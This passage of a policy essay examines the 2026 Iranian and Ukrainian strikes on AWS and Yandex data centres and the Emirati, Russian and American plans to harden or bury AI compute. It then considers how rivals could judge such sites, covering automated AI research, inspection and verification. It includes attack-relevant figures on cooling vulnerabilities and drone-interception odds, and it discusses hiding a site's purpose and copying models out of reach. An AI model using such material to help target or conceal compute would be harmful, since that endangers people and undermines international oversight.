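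AWS had planned for losing a data centre, but not for losing several at once. It divides each region into at least three "availability zones", all within 100 kilometres of each other. They are far enough apart that a fire or power cut should affect only one, but an attacker can deliberately hit several on the same day, which accidents rarely do. In Bahrain the damage affected several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

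In September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had recovered by then because they had backups or could copy surviving data to another region. AWS was still replacing equipment after six months. Distant copies had helped customers far more than anything at the sites.

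Iran's Fars news agency gave one of several Iranian reasons for the attacks, saying that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. The accusation of military use had some basis. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the US military runs some of its computing on AWS, including the AI model Claude for some intelligence tasks, though it isn't known whether the attack disrupted any of this.

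After a later strike on Bahrain, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they were responding to assassinations and would punish American technology companies "much more severely" if the assassinations continued, according to Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles. They called this a response to an American attack on an unfinished nuclear power station, according to Kamiar (2026), *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*. Neither Amazon nor Bahrain had confirmed the claim at the time.

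An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point interprets the campaign as a way to punish important American companies and their customers in the Gulf, and to threaten further punishment. Another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets. None of Iran's stated reasons involved stopping anyone from building more advanced AI.

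### Ukraine's attacks on Yandex

Russia had been attacking Ukrainian data centres before Ukraine attacked Russian ones, and Kyiv called its strikes a response. On the night of 7–8 October, drones started a fire at Yandex's data centre in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow. They hit another in Kaluga on 9 October and a third in Vladimir that weekend, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). Of Yandex's six data centres in Russia, the two in Sasovo and Vladimir stopped working completely, and the one in Kaluga lost several modules.

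Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that because of the attacks, some Russians couldn't access their money, people with diabetes had trouble with their glucose-monitoring services, and customers in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan couldn't order taxis.

The three sites also housed the supercomputers Yandex uses to train its AI models. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), fire and smoke probably seriously damaged all three machines. The data centres cool their equipment with outside air, which may have carried soot into the electronics. Cleaning could take months, and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years.

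The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) gives a shorter estimate of up to six months for delivering replacement equipment. Most of that equipment may be easier to buy than the AI chips, which are American designs that Russia struggles to get. Both estimates date from the first week after the strikes, so neither is very reliable.

Amazon had committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, so losing a few buildings in the Gulf was a small setback to its AI work, while Yandex may have lost years. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that sabotage could delay a dangerous AI project, and this comparison suggests that the length of the delay depends heavily on whether the owner can get more chips. But the strikes didn't change who was ahead in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned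 university that Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

Ukraine later hit other targets, including a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes the attacks as part of a wider effort to weaken Russia's economy by hitting infrastructure that its largest businesses need. *Russian companies are allegedly looking abroad for data centers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November Ukraine had struck data centres in six regions, the remaining cloud servers were about 90 per cent full, and companies were looking for space in Kazakhstan.

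### What the owners now plan to build

The largest project affected is the Emirates' planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which includes Stargate UAE. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, says the Emirates will now probably spread most of the project around the country. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster, will stay near an air base that hosts American troops.

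To protect against drones and missiles, the planners are adding interceptors and jamming equipment, and will probably use blast-resistant concrete and install backup power and cooling. They may also build some facilities underground, and are considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going as planned, and Reuters couldn't find out how close the new design was to final.

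Reuters reported no objection to this protection from Iran or any other rival. Iran had threatened Stargate UAE in a video in April, months before the redesign became public.

In October, Russia's digital ministry approved its own recommendations, which rank data centres by what would stop working without them, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026). The top category covers any site whose loss would disrupt the government for at least an hour. Those still under construction should go underground or into bunkers, while existing ones should become harder to see from the air and get layered defences. Operators have already started putting up anti-drone nets. The measures could raise providers' prices by up to 10 per cent.

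Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, is in talks with the mining company Nornickel about building an underground data centre. Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026) cites the newspaper Vedomosti, whose sources said that building underground could protect against drones and certain missiles. A Rostelecom source described burial as the last of three levels of protection, after keeping copies of data at a backup site and spreading computing over several locations. Amazon's experience suggests that this is the right order. Neither The Insider nor Meduza reports any Ukrainian objection to the plan.

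The American plan is much smaller. Traysar, which develops underground infrastructure for the US military, has joined with Armada, which makes modular data centres that can run wherever there is electricity. ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026) says they want to use Traysar's truck-mounted drilling rig to bury computing units close to the operations they would support. The units would run AI, communications and command systems. They could work without outside networks and would keep running if infrastructure on the surface failed. The companies don't name a particular weapon the units are meant to withstand, and the article mentions no foreign reaction.

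Armada's largest module uses 10 megawatts, a hundredth of the power planned for the first phase of Stargate UAE. A few of these modules could support military commanders but couldn't train a leading AI model, so this plan is the most silo-like of the three. So far the companies are only exploring it.

### Why the cooling is harder to bury than the chips

The chips themselves need far less than ten square miles. A rack of AI chips can use more than 100 kilowatts, according to the Modern War Institute, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary servers. A 1-gigawatt site would therefore hold at most about 10,000 AI racks. At three square metres each, they would fit into a cavern of 30,000 square metres, which is about three times the floor area of an average data centre but not impossible to build.

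Heat is a bigger problem, because nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which has to leave the cavern as fast as the chips produce it. The table gives rough figures for two ways of removing it, assuming that outside air moves at 10 metres per second and warms by 15°C as it passes through.

| Power used | Air needed per second | Size of the air shaft | Or water evaporated per day |
|---|---|---|---|
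| 10 megawatts | 550 cubic metres | 55 square metres | 360 tonnes |
| 200 megawatts | 11,000 cubic metres | 1,100 square metres | 7,200 tonnes |
| 1 gigawatt | 55,000 cubic metres | 5,500 square metres | 36,000 tonnes |

Cooling a buried one-gigawatt data centre with air would take an intake shaft with about three-quarters of the area of a football pitch, and an exhaust shaft of the same size. Both shafts would be easy to find and hard to protect, and smoke could get in, as it may have done at Yandex.

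Pumped water is much more compact. If it warms by 10°C, about 24 cubic metres per second would carry away a gigawatt, through one pipe roughly three metres wide and another for the return. The chips could then sit deep underground. But the water has to release its heat somewhere, which means large cooling units on the surface unless there is a river or sea nearby. The Soviet Union used the Yenisei River to cool its reactors inside the mountain at Krasnoyarsk-26. Fordow never had a cooling problem on this scale, because centrifuges use far less power.

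Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, says an attacker can take a data centre fully offline by knocking out some of its chillers. An attack on the electricity supply can do the same. A gigawatt of power arrives through lines and transformers on the surface or from a nearby power station. Backup generators can go underground, but they need fuel, fresh air and an exhaust.

A data centre also needs cables to reach its users. Iran has drawn up plans to attack undersea cables in the Gulf if the war resumes, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). Cutting them might not stop a training run, which can take place within one site, but it could disconnect customers abroad.

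Even a perfect shelter protects only the chips inside it. Chips fail or become outdated within a few years, so the owner has to keep bringing in new ones. A country that can't buy or make them would gradually lose its buried computing power. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that Russia's AI industry was already short of chips and electricity before the attacks, and bunkers would not fix either shortage.

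Buried data centres would also be slow to build. MAIM's proponents estimate that they would take three to five times as long as ordinary ones. If an ordinary data centre takes two years, a buried one would take six to ten. A government that expected the AI race to be decided within five years would have little use for one, and its rivals would have years to notice the digging.

MAIM's proponents have some reason to stress how hard it is to bury data centres, because their scheme depends on data centres staying exposed. Their estimate also shouldn't apply to every kind of burial. Reuters notes that companies in the United States, China and Europe have already put data centres in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers, where much of the digging had been done. Burying a 10-megawatt module should be much quicker than burying a gigawatt campus.

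### Protection against drones and against heavy bombs

Chan points out that AWS's guards, fences and cameras were there to keep out intruders, not missiles. Protecting a site against drones means adding nets, jammers, interceptors, stronger roofs and spare cooling. Brookings warns that such measures are expensive and may not reliably stop sustained attacks by swarms of cheap drones. If the defences stop 90 per cent of drones, an attacker who sends 20 still has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If they stop 99 per cent, the chance is still 18 per cent. So the site also needs enough spare chillers and generators, spread far enough apart, to keep running after a few hits.

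A concrete roof that stops a drone would do almost nothing against the heaviest American bunker-busters. It is still unclear how well Fordow withstood them. The reports on the Emirati, Russian and American plans give no depths and don't mention bunker-busters. A mine or a mountain might be deep enough to protect a data centre from them, but Vedomosti's sources claimed protection only against drones and certain missiles.

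The weapons a site can withstand affect which rivals can still put off an attack. If China put nets and jammers around its data centres, the United States could still bomb them later, so it would face no new deadline for attacking. It would mainly lose the chance to sabotage them cheaply with smuggled drones. If China put the same computers under 200 metres of rock with protected cooling, the United States might lose the option of bombing them.

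A weaker rival could lose its only means of attack much sooner. Iran has missiles and drones but no heavy bombers, so Emirati defences might eventually put Stargate UAE beyond its reach, much as Fordow was beyond Israel's. But Iran has given no sign of fearing what the Emirates might do with the AI they produce.

### Protecting an economy at war

Most of the computing these attacks disrupted did everyday work such as handling payments, running websites and taking taxi orders. Russia's recommendations likewise rank sites by how much the government and economy depend on them, not by how advanced their AI is. Protecting such sites keeps a country running during an attack, so it is closer to protecting a power station or a grain store than a missile silo or Fordow. A silo preserves a nuclear deterrent, and Israel feared that Fordow would shelter a rush for a decisive advantage.

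An enemy may still dislike the hardening of a data centre, because it would lose some leverage. Iran can put pressure on the Emirates, and through them on the United States, by threatening Stargate UAE, and Ukraine can make the war more costly for Russia by hitting Yandex. But neither has said that it must destroy a data centre now or face a much stronger opponent in five years, so there is no deadline like Barak's. If a site became too hard to hit, the attacker could target cables or power lines instead.

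The lack of reported objections is weak evidence that rivals don't mind. The plans are only a few months old. Ukraine is already at war with the owner of the data centres it attacks, so it has little reason to complain about nets and can look for ways around them instead. The American plan is so small that a rival may not have noticed it.

The Emirates and Russia both started planning protection for data centres within months of the attacks, and both had obvious reasons that had nothing to do with dominating AI. Two governments are too few to estimate how often a peaceful state would harden its data centres after an attack, which the invented figures used earlier to test Hendrycks and Khoja's claim put at 80 per cent. But to judge intent, rivals would need to look at what a site contains and how it could be used, as well as how well protected it is.

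None of the data centres attacked in 2026 was known to be part of a bid for AI dominance. Stargate UAE, which Iran has threatened, is planned to be much larger, but it relies on American chips and partners. The mountain sites under discussion are for sensitive data, not for training the most advanced models. The attackers were already fighting wars that had begun for other reasons. It is still unknown how the United States would react if China buried its largest training site in peacetime, or how China would react if the United States did.

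## What decides how a protected data centre should be read

A satellite can show that a country is digging a cavern big enough for a data centre, but not what the chips inside will do. A rival government would have to judge the site from other evidence. The earlier cases suggest six questions it should ask:

- What will the chips run?
- Will the site preserve an existing balance of power or shift it?
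- Will the protection end a rival's option to wait and attack later?
- Is the site deeper than ordinary threats, such as drones and saboteurs, would require?
- Can outsiders check how the owner uses it?
- Do both sides have similar protection?

The two most important factors are whether a shift in power is coming, which gives a rival a motive to attack, and whether the rival will lose the option to wait, which sets a deadline. In the enrichment example, losing that option was enough to make attacking at once the better choice. Even a very deep site creates no deadline if it doesn't shift power.

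How deep a data centre is buried is better evidence of which rivals will soon be unable to attack it than of what its owner intends. Similar protection on both sides helps because neither has to fear that a war would destroy only its own compute, but it doesn't help a third country that has no protected compute.

None of the questions is about whether the owner could retaliate with nuclear weapons. That ability affects what a rival does about a site more than how the rival views it. The United States, for example, left the reactors at Krasnoyarsk-26 alone, but never found them reassuring.

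### Chips that change jobs and models that can be copied

A silo holds a weapon, and an enrichment plant makes the material for one. A data centre can do something like both jobs by running AI models and training new ones, and its owner can often switch between the two by loading different software. A large training run needs fast links between thousands of chips, which a site built only to run models may lack. But if the owner has installed those links, an outsider will see no construction when the site's purpose changes.

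Training and inference also overlap. Developers now train many models partly by having them attempt a problem many times and then adjusting them towards the attempts that worked. Producing those attempts is inference, so an inspector who found most of a site's chips running inference couldn't conclude that nobody was training a model there.

The other big difference is that a finished AI model can be copied. Iran could hide its enriched uranium from the bombers but couldn't copy it. A model made of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a single drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it to another site in about 13 minutes, so its owner could have copies at ten sites the same day.

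An owner who only wants a model to survive an attack can keep a copy in a safe at almost no cost. Burying thousands of chips makes sense only if the owner wants to keep using them during or after the attack, so a rival should ask why the owner would need that much working compute then.

Because a model can be copied, a rival could also catch up by stealing it instead of bombing the data centre. Cyber hardening helps prevent theft and burying the data centre does not, so a rival that relied on theft to keep up might find cyber hardening more alarming than a new bunker.

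### When running a model helps to make the next one

A data centre that only ran finished models would be a poor match for an enrichment plant. Automated AI research makes the match closer, because inference then helps produce the next model.

The best public evidence on how far this has gone comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee those systems, and how companies divide their compute. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August.

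"Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The share of work Claude led had been below 1 per cent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude then examined how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but Claude did none of it entirely on its own.

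Claude did the grading, so the exact percentage deserves less weight than the steep rise since February. The share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks on that question, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises its findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

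The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. Suppose a country and its rival are level and only the country speeds up. After a year, it would be about five weeks ahead at 1.1 times the old pace, a year ahead at twice the pace, and almost two years ahead at 2.9 times. Few governments would risk a war over a five-week lead. The rival would probably have AI helpers too, which would shrink the gap.

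More of this research may come to depend on how many chips a country can run. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI systems fully develop their own successors and only compute limits the pace. Chips would then be quite closely comparable to centrifuges. Anthropic's figures for August suggest its research hadn't reached that point.

The size of an inference site therefore matters. Suppose one rack of AI chips can run ten automated researchers. An owner could truthfully describe both a 10-megawatt bunker with 100 racks and a 1-gigawatt campus with 10,000 racks as inference sites, but the bunker could run 1,000 automated researchers and the campus could run 100,000.

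### Telling defence from preparation for attack

Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* asked when the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. He thought the answer depended on whether attack or defence had the advantage, and on whether weapons and policies for attack looked different from those for defence.

If defence has the advantage and can be told apart from attack, peaceful states can protect themselves without threatening anyone, and an aggressor's weapons purchases reveal its intentions. If attack has the advantage but the two can still be told apart, peaceful states at least get some warning. The worst case is when attack has the advantage and the two look the same, because even a state that wants only safety has to prepare in ways that frighten its neighbours.

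Jervis also saw that nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels of offensive and defensive, because what something is for depends on the situation as well as on the object. A shield over a country's cities helps it strike first, while submarine missiles too inaccurate to hit silos are mainly useful for retaliation.

Large data centres now do badly on both of Jervis's tests. They are easy to damage, and a site that serves ordinary customers looks much like one that is developing a decisive advantage. A government that hardens its data centres makes them more difficult to damage, but it may do worse on the second test because hardening can also make a site's purpose harder to see.

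Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost identical, and it runs through so much of the economy and the armed forces that an inspector would learn too much. Nuclear energy is outside the dead zone because an IAEA inspector at a power station learns little about the country's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI". They also expect AI to shorten the time needed to turn civilian technology into a military tool, in some cases from months to hours.

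They don't think the resemblance is inevitable, and one of their examples is the missile silo. In the 1960s the superpowers at first deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos at remote sites, while civilian agencies kept their rockets above ground and designed them to carry heavy loads. Hardening made the missiles much easier to recognise, although that wasn't its purpose.

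Burial could do the same for military AI if only military sites were built underground. Vaynman and Volpe suggest running military AI on separate networks with distinct hardware. If states also kept those systems in small bunkers and left their training campuses on the surface, any large excavation would stand out. The Emirati and Russian plans make this less likely, since both could put civilian computing underground too.

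Vaynman and Volpe may be too pessimistic about inspecting buildings. Their argument is strongest for agreements about what a model can do, which might require access to its code and training data, but an inspector can count racks without seeing either.

### What inspectors could and couldn't see

Inspectors could measure a site's electricity use, count its chips and trace the cables between them. This would show the most the site could do, whatever software the owner loaded. Inspectors might also seal the fast links between groups of chips, so that the owner couldn't join the groups for a large training run without breaking the seals.

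Such limits would be much less useful against automated research, because thousands of automated researchers could work in separate groups. Inspectors would have to look at a model's work to find out whether it was answering customers or designing its successor, and that work is what the owner most wants to keep private.

According to Patell and Guest, a rival has to be confident that the AI systems it knows about can't or won't do certain dangerous things, and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. In February 2026 they called the technology for checking known systems "relatively nascent". Ruling out unknown ones might require tracking large amounts of compute across a whole country. Limits built into chips might help, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that this technology could take several more years.

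METR's work at Anthropic shows that such checks are difficult even when the owner cooperates. METR saw internal data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, yet its estimate still covered a very wide range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

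METR and Anthropic also read some of the evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rival government would get less access than METR did and would have less reason to trust the owner's explanations.

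METR published its main conclusions without revealing the secrets it had seen. A neutral group might do the same for two rival governments, if both trusted it and believed that it had seen the right building.

The alternative is to judge from outside. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, which takes evidence from inside the companies. A rival without that evidence would have to rely on spies and satellites, and the essay in AI Frontiers gives four reasons to expect mistakes:

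- Counting chips and data centres can miss better algorithms. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 seems to have surprised senior American officials in January 2025.
- A breakthrough may come too quickly for anyone to confirm it and respond.
- Many companies, some with several sites, may share the important work.
- Spying to watch a project looks much like spying to steal from it, so the watching can itself raise tensions.

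In another of the essay's scenarios, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what turns out to be a national cloud service. Some invented numbers show how easily this could happen. Suppose a government watches 50 large data centres, one of which houses a bid for dominance. Its methods have an 80 per cent chance of flagging the dangerous site, but also flag 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It should expect about five false alarms, and any site it flags has only about a 14 per cent chance of being the dangerous one. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, that chance rises to about 62 per cent, which is still a poor basis for firing missiles.

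Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that threats of sabotage can keep the peace only while states can see each other's projects clearly and reach them. They judge that states probably can do both today, since training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. Burying a data centre would make it harder to reach, but a rival could still estimate how much compute was running by measuring the escaping heat.

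### Promises backed by something to lose

Inspections can't show what the owner will do after it has pulled ahead. One answer that Patell and Guest consider is a promise that the United States would be worse off for breaking.

Spending heavily in advance to look trustworthy doesn't help. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, so it would spend as heavily.

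One proposal is almost the reverse of burying chips at home. The United States would place a large number of AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely for training or inference. If the United States broke its promise not to seek dominance, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive American government that valued dominance at 100 units would break the promise if the chips were worth 30, but would do better to keep it if they were worth 120.

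Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think it very unlikely that Washington would accept it today. They also acknowledge that it could fail if AI made the United States so rich that losing the chips hardly mattered, or so strong that it could take them back. The attacks in the Gulf suggest that someone else might destroy the chips first.

A weaker promise could still be useful, because rivals don't know whether a lead in AI would be decisive or how its owner would use it. In the enrichment example, the rival attacked a plant that was about to become safe from attack only if it put the chance of a dash for a weapon above 25 per cent. If a promise lowers the rival's estimate from 30 per cent to 20, its expected loss falls from 30 to 20 if it waits but only from 26 to 24 if it attacks, so it would wait despite considerable doubts.

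### Four sites compared

The four sites below are hypothetical, and the owner in each case is a major power with a rival of similar strength.

| | Small buried military inference site | Commercial campus shielded against drones | Buried training site open to inspection | Secret mountain site running automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it runs | Warning, command and cyber defence | Customers' services and some AI work | Training of leading models | AI systems developing their successors |
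| Effect on the balance of power | Mostly preserves it | Probably small | Could shift it | Could shift it quickly |
| Does protection end the option to wait? | Yes, but the option was worth little | No, heavy bombs would still work | Perhaps, depending on power and cooling | Yes, through depth and secrecy |
| Deeper than ordinary threats require? | Yes, but military threats explain it | No | Yes | Yes |
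| Can outsiders check its use? | Hardly, though they may estimate its size | Partly | Yes, while inspectors have access | No |
| Could both sides have the same protection? | Easily | Easily | Yes, by agreement | Neither could be sure |
| Closest comparison | Missile silo | Power station | Enrichment plant under inspection | Fordow before Iran declared it |

**The small military site** is closest to a silo because it helps a government understand and respond to an attack. A rival that wasn't planning a disarming strike would lose little if it couldn't destroy the bunker. Secrecy about the software is tolerable because a 10-megawatt site can't train a leading model.

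The site could become much more threatening without growing if it ran different workloads. If its models tracked the rival's submarines and mobile missiles well enough to target them, the site would support a first strike. The rival would then see it more as the President's Commission saw the SS-18.

The number of sites matters too. A hundred such bunkers would use a gigawatt in total, and automated research is easier to divide among separate sites than a training run is. A rival would have to judge what the bunkers could do together, and at that scale they would resemble an enrichment plant much more closely.

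The commercial campus is more like a power station, and a major power could bomb it later despite its shielding. The campus could still be dangerous, because it may contain far more compute than the military bunker.

If the owner turned most of those chips over to automated research, the campus would resemble an enrichment plant in the open. A rival would have reason to worry but could still put off acting, provided it noticed the change. If the owner then moved the work under 200 metres of rock, the rival would also face a deadline for acting.

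**The inspected training site** is the hardest to classify. It produces something that could shift the balance of power, and it is deep enough to survive many attacks. Inspectors can warn a rival that the owner has started something forbidden, but the rival may no longer be able to act on the warning, as Barak feared with Fordow.

The owner could answer this by leaving the power lines and cooling units exposed, so that rivals could stop the site without reaching the chips. Much of this equipment would be on the surface anyway, and the owner would mostly have to leave it unarmoured. This would reassure rivals but make the site less useful in a war. If both countries had such a site, under the same rules and with similar numbers of chips, each would also have less reason to fear that the other was getting far ahead.

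Expelling the inspectors would, within a day, make the site more like a buried enrichment plant. An AI developer could change course faster than Iran did at Fordow, and it could copy its best model to another site before the inspectors had left.

**The secret mountain site** would give a rival almost every reason for alarm. Its work could shift the balance of power, the rival couldn't safely delay a decision, and outsiders couldn't tell how far the research had progressed. It would be worse than Fordow in one respect, because its owner could send the finished product elsewhere in minutes.

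A site like this would probably have to be fairly small to stay secret. At 50 megawatts it would hold about 500 racks and would heat roughly 1.2 cubic metres of water per second by 10°C. A large river might dilute that heat enough to make it hard to notice. A gigawatt site would be much harder to hide. An owner that wanted more compute would find it easier to declare the building and lie about its use, so a rival should worry at least as much about a declared site whose purpose it can't confirm as about a secret one.

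Announcing the site wouldn't by itself change its category, as Iran found when it declared Fordow. Inspection would make it more like the buried training site, and as with that site, there would also have to be some way to stop the work. If the chips were running hospital records and tax systems, the site would be no more threatening than a power station, but the owner would have to let someone in to show this.
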